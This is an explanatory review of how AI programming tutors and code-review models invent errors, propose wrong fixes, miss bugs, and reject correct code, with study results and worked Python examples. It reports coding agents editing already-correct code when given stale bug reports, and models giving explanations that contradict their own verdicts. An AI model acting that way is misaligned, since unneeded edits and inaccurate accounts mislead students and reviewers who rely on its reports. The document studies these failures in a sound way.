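# Invented errors and wrong fixes from AI programming tutors, and the verifiers that check them

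## How a language model helps a student debug, and how the help goes wrong

An AI programming tutor is software that uses a large language model to answer students' questions about their code. A large language model is a system trained on large amounts of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. Students use these tutors to get explanations of concepts and exercises, and often for debugging, which means finding out why a program doesn't work as intended and fixing it. Some universities run their own tutor, typically instructed to give hints rather than complete solutions. Some students instead paste their code into a general chatbot. Both kinds of tool can report a bug that doesn't exist or recommend a change that breaks a working program, and beginners have trouble recognizing these mistakes.

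In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025) had first-year computer science students in Barcelona judge feedback from GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. One exercise was run-length encoding, which turns AAABB into A3B2. GPT-4 Turbo listed nonexistent problems in a correct program for this exercise, and six of ten students thought the feedback identified real errors. About as many, five of ten, believed the model when it identified real errors in a faulty program for the same exercise. Many of the students who judged a piece of feedback correctly had run the code to check it. Ten answers about one program cannot establish a rate, and models have improved much since then. But students would still have difficulty checking feedback from a model that makes fewer mistakes.

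### What the model receives and what it has to decide

When a student sends a question, the tutor software assembles an input for the model. The two most useful parts are the student's code and the requirement, which is the written statement of what the program must do. The rest of the input varies considerably between tutor designs.

*Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser, 2026) describes a Python tutor that sends a language model the student's message, an identifier linking it to the earlier conversation, and, unless the student leaves them out, the task description and the code currently in the editor. The tutor works independently of the system that marks the homework with automatic tests. The tutor in *Iris* (2024) also receives build errors and the results of unit tests, small checks that each run the program on a chosen input and compare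 the outcome with the expected one. *DebugTA* (2025) adds a pool of correct programs that other students submitted earlier. These serve as a reference solution, a program known to meet the requirement, which the instructor usually supplies. Al-Hossami, Bunescu and colleagues (2024) provide the most information in *Can Language Models Employ the Socratic Method?* Their model receives the tests, a description of the bug and at least one working fix, and only has to produce a good question to ask the student.

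The extra material leaves the model with fewer decisions to make. Given only a requirement and some code, the model has to decide whether there is a fault, find the line, work out why the student wrote it, and choose how much to reveal. The student's reason matters because a misreading of the exercise needs a different hint from a false belief about how Python works. A failing test establishes that there is a fault before the model generates anything. *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023) defines its tutor's input as a program that fails at least one test, so the tutor should never be given a correct program. If a student asks "is this right?" and the tutor has no test results, the model has to decide whether there is a fault from the code and the requirement alone.

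After the tutor replies, the student may edit the program, run it, ask a follow-up question, or believe the reply and move on. If the conversation continues, the reply becomes part of the model's next input, whether or not it was true.

### A correct program and three bad replies

Take a very small exercise. The requirement is to return the largest number in a non-empty list, and a student has written this:

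```
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        if xs[i] > best:
            best = xs[i]
    return best
```

Python counts positions from 0, so `xs[0]` is the first number in the list. The loop visits the rest, because `range(1, len(xs))` starts at 1 and stops just before the length of the list. On [3, 9, 4], `best` starts at 3, becomes 9, and stays at 9 when the loop reaches 4. The program works on every non-empty list because `best` is the largest number seen so far when the loop starts, and each pass keeps that true. If the list has only one number, the loop does nothing and the function returns that number.

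Suppose the student asks whether the program is right, and the tutor replies, "Your loop skips the first element." This is an invented error, a claim that a program has a fault it does not have. The loop does start at the second number, but this does no harm because `best` already holds the first. The claim is persuasive because a student who checks only that line will find that the tutor has described it accurately.

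Another possible reply is "It crashes on an empty list." Here the claim about behaviour is entirely true: an empty list has no `xs[0]`, and Python stops with an error. But under the requirement the list is never empty, so the crash is no fault, and a tutor that presents it as one has again invented an error. Any extra code it proposes for the empty case is an unwarranted fix. That term covers a change that the requirement does not call for, and also one that leaves the real fault in place or breaks working code. (A tutor could reasonably mention the empty list as an aside, as long as it told the student that the exercise rules it out.)

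"Start with `best = 0`" is the worst of the three replies because following it breaks a correct program. If the student also makes the loop start from the first number, the program still works on [3, 9, 4] and on any other list that contains a positive number. On [-5, -2, -9], however, it returns 0, which is not in the list, while the original returned -2. If the student changes only the line the tutor mentioned, the result is worse. The loop now skips the first element, which is the bug the tutor had earlier made up, and [7, 3, 4] gives 4.

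Faulty programs bring other mistakes. Change one line of the student's program:

```
    for i in range(1, len(xs) - 1):
```

A beginner can easily make this mistake by thinking that `range` includes its end point, since the last position in the list is `len(xs) - 1`. But `range` stops one short of its end point, so the loop never reaches the last number, and the function returns 4 on [3, 4, 9].

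A tutor might see that the answer is wrong and suggest changing `>` to `>=`. This is a misdiagnosis, a real fault blamed on the wrong cause or the wrong line. It is also an unwarranted fix, since the function still returns 4. Or the tutor might work through [3, 9, 4], correctly arrive at 9, and tell the student that the program is fine. This is a missed bug. The tutor's working is correct, but the bug doesn't show on a list whose largest number is not at the end.

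A tutor with the right diagnosis still has to choose how much to reveal. Al-Hossami and colleagues rank possible questions by how much each one reveals and exclude any that states the fix. For the faulty loop, asking what the function returns for [3, 4, 9] would be a mild hint, while asking which values `range(1, len(xs) - 1)` produces reveals much more. Hints phrased as questions are no safer than statements, though. "Which element does your loop never check?" is a good question about the faulty program, but a tutor who asks it of the student with the correct program is inventing an error.

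### Reading code and running it

All of these replies depend on a judgment about what the program does. To make that judgment, a tutor can either run the program on some input and look at the result, or have the model read the code and work out what would happen.

A model that reads code without running it has to predict what the code will do. It may write out the steps one by one, and on [3, 9, 4] it has only two passes of the loop to get right. Longer runs are harder. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) includes a short program that loops over a string of zeros and ones while updating a few running totals. The program prints 9 when given five characters and 251502 when given 1,002. A computer handles both in the same way, but a model must either carry the totals through 1,002 repetitions without a mistake or find a shortcut. Current models are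 good at such predictions but not dependable. The best one in that benchmark got 93% of the outputs right on the shorter runs and 77% on the longer ones.

Running the code, instead of predicting what it will do, is enough to catch some of the bad replies. If the loop ignored the first number, [9, 3, 4] would give 4. It gives 9, so the complaint is false. The `best = 0` fix is also wrong, because on [-5, -2, -9] it gives 0 instead of -2.

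Running the program on an empty list confirms the crash that the tutor complained about, and a student could easily take that as proof that the tutor was right. But whether the crash matters depends on the requirement, which a test run can't show. Testing also covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. The faulty loop passes on [3, 9, 4], and would pass on a hundred other lists with the largest number before the end. Reading the code can do better, at least in principle, because an argument like the one about `best` holding the largest number so far covers every list. But a model can produce a wrong argument of that kind that sounds just as convincing.

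### Counting the mistakes

To measure how often a tutor goes wrong, researchers usually start with its verdict on the whole program. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Model calls it correct | Model calls it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is correct** | Right verdict | False rejection |
| **Program is faulty** | False acceptance | Right verdict |

The false-rejection rate is the share of correct programs that the model calls wrong, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of faulty programs that it calls correct. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) uses these terms, but other papers use names that are easy to confuse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) calls the rejection of a correct program a "false negative" because it counts a correct program as the positive result. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning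 and Kiesler, 2026) calls the diagnosis of a nonexistent error a "false positive" because it counts a bug as the positive result.

The chance that a particular bug report is false depends on the share of submitted programs that are correct, as well as on the two error rates. Suppose students submit 100 correct programs and 20 faulty ones to a tutor with a false-rejection rate of 10% and a false-acceptance rate of 5%. The tutor rejects 10 of the correct programs and 19 of the faulty ones. Although both error rates seem low, more than a third of its 29 bug reports are about correct programs.

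The table also doesn't show mistakes in the feedback when the tutor's verdict is right. A tutor might correctly reject the faulty loop but wrongly blame the comparison sign, or it might report a real error and add an invented one. Somebody has to check the feedback itself to catch these mistakes.

Some tutors use a verifier for part of that work. The verifier is separate from the component that writes the reply, and it checks a claim, a fix, a planned reply or the student's work. It may run code, use a second model, or examine the student's work before the tutor replies.

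Two further measures apply when a tutor can withhold a reply that fails a check. Coverage is the share of requests for help that receive feedback, and precision is the share of the feedback shown to students that is correct. If 100 students ask for help and the tutor shows feedback to 70 of them, and that feedback is correct for 63, its coverage is 70% and its precision is 90%. Phung and colleagues define precision more strictly. They require a hint to be correct, informative and easy to understand, and to leave the student some of the work, so the same tutor could score lower under their definition.

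The two figures need to be read together. A tutor that answered one student correctly and turned away the other 99 would have a precision of 100%, even though some of those 99 would still have programs that do not work.

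## How often tutors invent errors and propose wrong fixes

Researchers usually measure these mistakes by collecting programs from a real course, having a model comment on them, and checking the comments by hand. Some newer studies also examine what a tutor told students during lessons. The share of feedback containing a mistake ranges from 2% to 100% across these studies, partly because the models differ and the researchers counted different things.

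### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo

One of the first measurements came from *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* (Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 150 help requests, ten for each of 15 exercises, from an open online course at Aalto University in Finland that teaches beginners the programming language Dart. Students could ask the staff for help once a submission had failed the automatic tests. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the exercise text and the student's code, and told it that the code did not work as expected. The teacher responsible for the course, who was one of the researchers, listed the real faults in each program, finding at least one in every case.

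GPT-3.5 named at least one real fault in 82% of its responses and all of them in 55%. It also invented an error in 48%. (The paper's abstract gives 90%, 57% and 40%, but those figures come from a first comparison of models on only 30 requests.)

In an exercise on printing a list in reverse order, GPT-3.5 found every fault in all ten programs but also invented errors in four of them. One student's loop started one position past the end of the list. GPT-3.5 identified this error but also recommended deleting an "extra" closing brace that the program needed. Following both suggestions would have fixed the loop but left the student with a program that doesn't run.

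The rate of invented errors varied a lot between exercises. It was nine in ten for a program that subtracts one number from another and one in ten for a program that prints a first and last name. Both exercises are very easy, so difficulty can't explain the gap. In 17 of the 150 responses, GPT-3.5 also suggested additions that were not part of the course, such as error handling.

*Feedback-Generation for Programming Exercises With GPT-4* (Azaiz, Kiesler and Strickroth, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 55 Java programs by students in Munich. Of these, 33 were meant to print the odd numbers from 1 to 10 and then "Boom!", and the other 22 were meant to implement a queue, which returns items in the order they were added. The researchers generated feedback three times for each program and analyzed all 165 outputs themselves. The corrections were entirely right in 60% of the outputs and only partly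 right in 40%. In 52%, they were both right and complete.

Unlike the Finnish sample, this one included many correct programs. Of those for the odd-numbers exercise, 57% had no fault. GPT-4 Turbo recognized about 68% of these as correct, but this figure is approximate because the feedback often didn't make clear whether a program was correct. The prompt's request for "all kinds of errors, including logical ones" may also have encouraged fault-finding.

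When a student started counting at 0 instead of 1, GPT-4 Turbo flagged this as a logical error, although the same output described the printed numbers as correct. In the queue exercise, it often flagged missing starting values for certain variables, although Java sets these automatically. It also misdiagnosed errors, such as blaming an out-of-range array position for a crash caused by using an empty reference.

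Even so, applying GPT-4 Turbo's corrections led to a correct program in all but two cases, including many where its explanation was wrong. A student was therefore less likely to end up with a broken program than to believe that a working one had been wrong, or to learn a false reason for a good change.

### A small model that runs on a personal computer

A university that uses a large commercial model has to send its students' code to an outside company. A small open model can run on the university's own machines or on a student's laptop. In *Open, Small, Rigmarole*, Azaiz, Kiesler and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, Llama 3.2 3B, with the same 55 Munich programs and prompt as the GPT-4 Turbo study. Since only the model changed, this is the fairest comparison between two models in this area.

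None of Llama's 165 outputs was fully correct, compared with 52% of GPT-4 Turbo's. About 86% mixed right and wrong advice, and 14% contained nothing right. In 38% of the outputs, every correction of a supposed error was false, although the style advice was acceptable. Llama recognized only 17% of the correct odd-numbers programs as correct.

Many of the errors it invented concerned syntax, the rules for how code must be written. For example, it reported that a semicolon was missing directly after `if` or `while`. Suppose a student follows that advice in a program that counts to 10:

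```
while (i <= 10);
```

In Java, the semicolon ends the loop before the lines that print and count, so the value of `i` never changes and the program runs forever. In four of the Finnish requests, students had made the same mistake themselves by putting a semicolon right after an `if` condition. Llama also told a student to remove the semicolon after a print statement, where Java requires one.

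The model hardly ever noticed real syntax errors, such as `if (size = 0)` where the student needed `==`. It also often supplied a complete corrected program, but for the queue exercise, all but one of these programs contained syntax errors.

### Tutors that talk

Jacobs and Kiesler (2025), in *GenAI Voice Mode in Programming Education*, recorded nine ninth-graders in Germany learning Python with a voice version of GPT-4o. The model received the exercise, the student's current code and the latest compiler output. Of its 416 pieces of feedback, 119 (28.6%) were incorrect. Feedback about mistakes in the code was wrong in 40 of 151 cases. Feedback on whether the student's result was right was wrong more often, in 29 of 52 cases.

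Many of the problems came from reading code aloud. The researchers had instructed the model to describe code in everyday language, but it often pronounced the symbols one by one, and 69 pieces of feedback contained garbled speech or nonsense. The 28.6% therefore includes pronunciation problems as well as wrong diagnoses, and the researchers did not count invented errors separately. Students still rated the tutor 5.65 out of 7 for competence and dependability.

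Jacobs and colleagues then studied a tutor that could also see the student's screen. They used a voice version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to help children with Scratch, a language in which programs are made of colored blocks that snap together. The researchers ran a pilot in November 2025, before any child used the tutor. One researcher, who also taught the children, chose three typical mistakes for each of eight exercises and built these 24 errors into Scratch projects. For each error, the researcher started a new conversation in a quiet room, described the problem in neutral terms, and asked follow-up questions until the program worked.

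The tutor gave 124 spoken replies in these conversations. In 6 replies (4.8%) it diagnosed a nonexistent error, and in 19 (15.3%) it made a factual error. Of the 51 replies about a real or supposed error, it overlooked an existing error in 8 and pointed to the wrong place in 18. The researchers questioned whether to let children use the tutor at all. They went ahead with a limit of about 45 minutes, a teacher in the room, and a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong.

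In December 2025, 23 children aged 9 to 13 worked with the tutor, which ran on a newer preview version of the model. The tutor produced 1,170 turns about the exercises. It missed an existing error in 371 of the 603 error-related turns, or 61.5%, compared with 15.7% in the pilot. In some of these turns it said nothing false because it was discussing something else while the error was on the screen. An error that stayed there for several turns could count several times. But the tutor sometimes plainly approved faulty work, such as when it told a child that blocks were nested correctly when they weren't.

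The tutor invented errors in 48 of the 1,170 turns, or 4.1%. For instance, it told a child to replace a "set x" block with a "change x" block that the child had already used. The rate looks low because most turns contained no diagnosis. The tutor reported an error in 232 turns, and in about one in five of those the error did not exist. In the other 184, it pointed out a real error, clearly or vaguely. The invented errors averaged about two per child in a single lesson, but they were unevenly spread, with 11 in one session.

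Wrong instructions were more common than invented errors. They occurred in 19.7% of the classroom turns, up from 7.3% in the pilot. For example, the tutor told a child to point a figure in direction −90 to make it move down, but in Scratch −90 is left.

The pilot had been much easier for the tutor. An adult described one known error at a time into a studio microphone, whereas the children interrupted the tutor and gave very short answers, most often "yes". Their microphones also picked up other voices. The researchers could not determine whether the mistakes came from the speech, the screen images or something else. Their counts also depend on judgment, because the researcher who taught the classes did most of the coding and the paper gives no measure of how well the coders agreed.

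After the lesson, 9 of the 23 children (39.1%) said they trusted the tutor's answers to always be correct. They had all seen the video, and the tutor had missed errors in 22 of the 23 sessions. Only seven children reported noticing that it sometimes made mistakes or talked nonsense.

### Written feedback in university courses

Models also make mistakes when they have a correct solution to compare with. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to give feedback in an online web development course. When a submission failed, the model received the exercise, a sample solution and the student's code, but not the test results. Students could rate the feedback Good or Poor. Of the 45 votes, 31 were Poor, and the researchers read each piece of feedback marked Poor to see what had gone wrong.

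In 12 cases, GPT-4o reported an error where there was none, because the course's own examples did the same thing as the student. The submission had failed the tests, so it did have a fault, but not the one in the feedback. GPT-4o also proposed a fix that belonged to an older version of the technology in 12 cases. (One piece of feedback could fall into several categories.) It found nothing wrong in seven programs that were failing tests, and in four cases it blamed the wrong thing and missed the real fault. Three of the Poor votes went to correct feedback that the student went on to use.

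Most of the votes came from a part of the course about technologies released after GPT-4o's training data ended. A model trained only on the old way of doing something can easily flag the new way as an error.

The votes can't show how common such feedback was. Students voted on very little of the feedback they received, and those who voted Poor had typically submitted about eight times by then. On average, the feedback seems to have helped. Among students who solved an exercise within half an hour, those with AI feedback needed roughly 11% to 19% less time than those without, depending on the type of feedback.

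In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, Heickal and Lan (2026) collected a much larger set of feedback from a Python course with 215 students in fall 2025. For some failing submissions, GPT-4o mini generated a short hint. For others, it generated a test case with the expected output.

The researchers could check the test cases by running them. About 66% were valid: the student's program failed them and the reference solution passed. Another 10% exposed no problem in the student's program. In the remaining 24%, the reference solution failed, so GPT-4o mini had given the wrong expected output. In the exercise about the largest number in a list, this would be like telling a student that [3, 9, 4] should give 4. Every correct program fails such a test, and a student who trusts it will look for a fault that isn't there.

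The researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, judge a sample of 442 hints, and it labeled nine of them (2.0%) incorrect. Some of the difference between 24% and 2% probably comes from the task, since a test case needs an exact output while a hint can be vague and still be true. The check on hints was also less strict, because a model can overlook a mistake in a hint, whereas running the reference solution exposes every wrong expected output.

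A large introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley gives students AI feedback whenever a submission fails a test. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined this feedback for 10,235 submissions, again with GPT-4.1 as the judge. According to GPT-4.1, the tutor accurately located a real mistake in 90.0% of its feedback in fall 2024 and 95.8% in fall 2025, when it had to match the student's code against an instructor-written list of common misconceptions before giving feedback. The researchers compared GPT-4.1's labels with those of two people on only 20 interactions and found moderate agreement.

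In both years, the Berkeley tutor ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Heickal and Lan chose GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, because of the cost of running a larger one for a class of that size. Students may therefore be using tutors much weaker than the best models of the day. None of these rates describes a tutor built on a leading model of late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes.

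### Comparing the rates

Putting the main results side by side shows how little they have in common:

| Study | Model | Programs | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellas and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | All faulty | Researchers | Invented error in 48% of responses |
| Azaiz and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Correct and faulty | Researchers | Something wrong in 40% of outputs |
| Azaiz and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Correct and faulty | Researchers | Something wrong in 100% of outputs |
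| Jacobs and Kiesler | GPT-4o, voice | Work in progress | Researchers | 28.6% of feedback incorrect |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, voice | Work in progress | Researchers | Invented error in 4.1% of turns |
| Heickal and Lan | GPT-4o mini | All failing tests | Reference solution | Wrong expected output in 24% of test cases |
| Heickal and Lan | GPT-4o mini | All failing tests | GPT-4.1 | 2.0% of hints incorrect |

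Gemini's rate of invented errors in the table is a tenth of GPT-3.5's, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because longer responses have more chances to contain a mistake. A turn in the Scratch study had a median length of 34 words, and many turns were just a question or some encouragement. GPT-4 Turbo's written feedback had a median length of 360 words and usually listed several issues. If feedback makes five independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. So about 41% of such feedback would contain a mistake, even though only 10% of the claims are wrong. A rate per turn also doesn't show how mistakes can add up over a conversation.

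Judges also differ in how strictly they rate feedback. The Munich researchers classed feedback as only partly correct if any component was wrong. In *Partnering with AI* (2025), teachers rated 55 of 60 pieces of AI feedback as correct and the other five as partly correct. The feedback may have been better, but teachers asked for an overall rating may also forgive a small false claim in otherwise useful advice.

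Most of the written feedback in these studies was about programs that had already failed a test, so any invented error appeared alongside a real fault. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a student with a correct program asks whether it is right. The false-rejection rate matters most in that case, but researchers have mostly measured it on code benchmarks. Among the studies of student feedback, only the two that used the Munich programs give an idea of it. On the odd-numbers exercise, GPT-4 Turbo failed to recognize about 32% of the correct programs, and Llama about 83%.

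## Why models find fault with correct code

The benchmark results on false rejection come from automated code review, where a model checks whether a program meets its requirement. A benchmark is a public collection of exercises with solutions and tests.

### Asking for more than a verdict

Jin and Chen used HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, three benchmarks of short Python functions. For each exercise, they paired a supposedly correct program with a faulty one to measure false rejection and false acceptance on the same tasks. Five models reviewed the programs without running them: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1.

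Each model reviewed every program under three prompts. The shortest asked whether the code met the requirement and allowed only a yes or no. A longer one also asked for a brief explanation. The longest asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

The models rejected more correct programs when they had to justify their verdicts. By Farrag's averages of the published results, the false-rejection rate was 41.9% for a verdict alone, about 51% for a verdict with an explanation, and 60.7% for a verdict with an explanation and a fix. The models also caught a few more faulty programs, with the false-acceptance rate falling from 11.5% for the shortest prompt to 7.9% for the longest.

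The size of the effect varied greatly. On MBPP, GPT-4o's false-rejection rate rose from 35.9% (184 false rejections) with the shortest prompt to 87.9% (451) with the longest, while Claude's rose from 58.5% to 62.3%. GPT-4o's false acceptances fell from 19 to almost none.

### The reasons models give

Jin and Chen also classified 4,190 false rejections by the main reason the model gave. Their four largest categories cover 87.2% of the cases. The examples here apply them to the correct program from earlier that returns the largest number in a non-empty list:

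| Reason given | Share | What a model might write about the example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 48.2% | "The loop doesn't keep track of the maximum properly." |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | "The function must handle an empty list." |
| Wrong boundary | 13.2% | "The loop stops before the last element." |
| Misread requirement | 11.7% | "The function should return the position of the largest number." |

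Complaints about wrong logic were often vague, with no input on which the program would fail, so they are hard for a student to check. A student can more easily test a specific claim, such as that the loop misses the last element, by running the program on a list like [3, 4, 9].

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, examined a sample of 15 false rejections from each of eight older models. In 33% of cases, the model criticized a statement that was not in the program or reported that something was missing when it was there. In another 19%, it misunderstood a statement in the program. Many false rejections therefore begin with a mistake about what the code contains or does rather than an unusually strict standard.

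### A replication, and some faulty "correct" programs

In November 2026, Farrag repeated Jin and Chen's experiment with six newer models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag used the same programs and prompts but first checked whether the benchmarks' labels were right.

The MBPP tests defined a function containing three checks, but the released code never called it, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 faulty ones. When Farrag ran the checks, all 252 failed, and so did 26 of the 533 supposedly correct programs.

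MBPP's 533 pairs also covered only 91 exercises, so rejecting one correct program could count as about six false rejections. Of the 528 distinct faulty programs, 277 did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the models were instructed to ignore. At least 28 of these programs appeared to be correct once Farrag restored the indentation, so a model that followed the instructions and accepted them would have been marked wrong.

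Farrag removed the programs whose labels disagreed with the strongest available tests or could not be checked, and added Java translations of the HumanEval exercises. This left 424 correct and 612 faulty programs. On this set, the six models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, 14.0% when they also explained it, and 16.0% when they also proposed a fix.

But a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and the errors that models seemed to invent were often bugs that the benchmark's creators had missed. Farrag looked more closely at the 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected under the longest prompt. Of these, 77 had a real defect. The requirement was too ambiguous to settle another 29 cases, and Farrag found no defect in 23. The other six kept their earlier classification. This check exposed 39 of the 77 defects for the first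 time, and a model had already described the defect in its explanation in 29 of those 39 cases.

One MBPP exercise, for example, asks for the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24. For an input of 7, the program labeled correct returns 6, but the factorial of 6 is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A model that rejects this program is right, but its verdict would be counted as a false rejection under the original label. The exercise's own example is also wrong. It gives 4 for an input of 5, but 24 is not divisible by 5.

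After Farrag corrected the disputed labels, the false-rejection rate was 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% with an explanation and a fix:

| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, disputed labels settled | 3.7% | 5.9% |

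The lowest rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched for defects mainly among programs that a model had rejected. They also depend on what counts as a defect. In 29 programs, the only fault appeared at a numeric limit, such as a number too large for a Java integer. If these programs count as correct, the rates become 5.0% and 8.7%. A teacher of beginners might well prefer to count them as correct, since a complaint about numeric limits is of little use to a student still learning to write loops.

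In both studies, asking for an explanation and a fix led models to reject more correct programs. This happened with all six newer models, and the relative increase was similar, at 37% to 51% depending on the scoring, compared with 45% in the original study. The studies differ in how often models rejected correct programs. The faulty labels can't explain most of this difference, because even with the original labels and scoring, the newer models rejected only a third as many programs as the older ones. Better models are a likely reason, but Farrag also changed the sampling settings, the system prompt and how the models were accessed, so the results can't separate these causes.

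More capable models made fewer of these mistakes. With the longest prompt and the audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, and Qwen 3.8 Flash 18.4%.

If 10 of 100 submissions were faulty, about a third of the rejected programs would be correct, even at Farrag's lowest estimate for the longest prompt.

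### What the proposed fixes do

A proposed fix is itself a program, so Farrag could run it. Jin and Chen had already used this idea to filter out false rejections. On the audited set, models proposed 406 usable fixes for programs labeled correct. Of these, 335 still passed the tests, 50 failed them and 21 did not run, so 71 fixes (17.5%) turned a passing program into a failing one. Most of the fixes that did not run had changed the function's name or the type of value it returned.

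Some of the 406 fixes repaired real defects in mislabeled programs. When Farrag excluded these programs, 121 fixes remained, and 35 of them (28.9%) failed or did not run. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 44%. The other fixes did no damage that the tests could detect, but they were unnecessary if the program was correct. A student who applied one would have a working program but would wrongly believe that the old one had been broken.

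Fixes for faulty programs were much better. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests (85.1% on the two strictest sets). Other models judged that the explanation identified the defect in 99.5% of these reviews. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 reviewed a faulty function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It worked through the code for 35 and 21, showed that the function would keep calling itself with the same two numbers, and proposed a fix that returned the right answer, 7.

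The comparison partly reflects whether the programs worked to begin with, since a change can break only a working program. But it still means that a model's skill at repairing faulty programs is a poor guide to whether it will leave a correct one alone.

### Requests that presuppose a fault

A request to fix a program suggests that something is wrong with it. Jin and Chen's longest prompt suggests this only mildly, because the model has to supply a fix only if it judges the program incorrect. But the model processes the whole prompt before giving its verdict, so the mention of a fix can still influence the verdict. Jin and Chen acknowledge that their longer prompts may also have suggested a stricter standard.

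Researchers can run a stronger test with coding agents, in which a model edits files and runs commands on its own, by giving them a report of a bug that no longer exists. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), researchers applied the correct fix before giving the agent the original bug report. All four models tested edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the agents could run the code and see the history of changes.

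The agents made fewer unnecessary edits to the same fixed code when the instructions explicitly allowed them to leave it alone. But they also too often left some code unchanged when it still needed a fix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited that code in only 18.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 6.4%.

These agents worked on real software projects, so their rates don't apply to short exercises. But a student who asks "what's wrong with my code?" probably influences a model in the same way, because the question presupposes a fault just as a bug report does. In the Finnish study of help requests, the researchers correctly told GPT-3.5 that the code did not work, which may have led the model to list extra errors.

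Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked two small models to fix C++ programs from programming contests, without telling them about earlier changes. In runs that started with a correct program, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, limited to one fix per step, broke a correct program 29% of the time and repaired a broken one only 6% of the time. When the model rewrote the whole program at each step, these figures were 17% and 4%.

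The researchers also compared the internal activity of the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, on programs it confidently judged buggy with its activity on programs it confidently judged bug-free. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activity while it was looking for bugs, it stopped editing, so every correct program stayed correct but no faulty one got fixed. At least in this model, justified and unjustified edits seem to depend on the same internal signal.

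### Critics that look for faults

Training may be another cause. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that critiques code to help human reviewers. CriticGPT was trained mostly on programs into which people had deliberately inserted bugs. A model trained this way could easily learn to report a bug in every program.

CriticGPT, which was trained on faulty programs, invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than human reviewers did. But ChatGPT, which did not have this training, did so even more often. Training on faulty programs therefore can't be the whole explanation, and in this case it may have reduced the problem.

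McAleese and colleagues found clearer evidence of a trade-off. Longer critiques were more likely both to catch a particular bug and to contain an invented one. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Looking harder for faults can be worthwhile if a model would otherwise miss many of them. Farrag's six models had little room to improve, because they accepted only 1.0% of the faulty programs when asked only for a verdict. The longest prompt reduced this to 0.8%, while false rejections rose by 5.4 percentage points.

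### Requirements that nobody wrote

Models also reject correct programs for breaking rules that aren't in the requirement. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) studied this in Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of designs, each with one correct and one faulty design, as confirmed by simulation. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while 11 of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

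Some rejections came from a misunderstanding of Verilog's own rules. In others, the model demanded a particular timing, reset method or coding convention that the specification never mentioned. This matches Jin and Chen's category of added requirements, and the careful checking of labels makes it harder to dismiss these cases as hidden defects. (The one design that all 12 models misjudged did turn out to conflict with its specification.)

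Models may be especially likely to find fault with correct code in beginner exercises, because these exercises leave so much unstated. Professional programmers often check for empty lists or invalid input, and a model that has learned from their code may treat such checks as necessary. That would explain why a tutor faults code for not handling an empty list when the exercise rules one out. Still, a model's stated reason doesn't prove what led to its verdict, especially if the verdict came first.

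### Verdicts that come before the reasoning

A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so if it writes "incorrect" first, the explanation that follows can't change that verdict. Mahmud's default prompt and Jin and Chen's longest one both had the model give its verdict first.

Mahmud tested whether the order matters on three models that usually gave short answers. One change to the prompt moved the explanation before the verdict. Another told the model to work through the design step by step. GPT-4.1 had the following false-rejection rates:

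| | No instruction to work step by step | Instruction to work step by step |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict first** | 58.8% | 61.4% |
| **Explanation first** | 33.3% | 19.3% |

Working step by step helped only when models did it before giving a verdict. When they gave the verdict first, they sometimes contradicted themselves. Gemma 4, for instance, called a design correct and then explained that it computed the wrong function. Jin and Chen saw similar contradictions. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the model rejected a program and then gave an explanation that supported accepting it.

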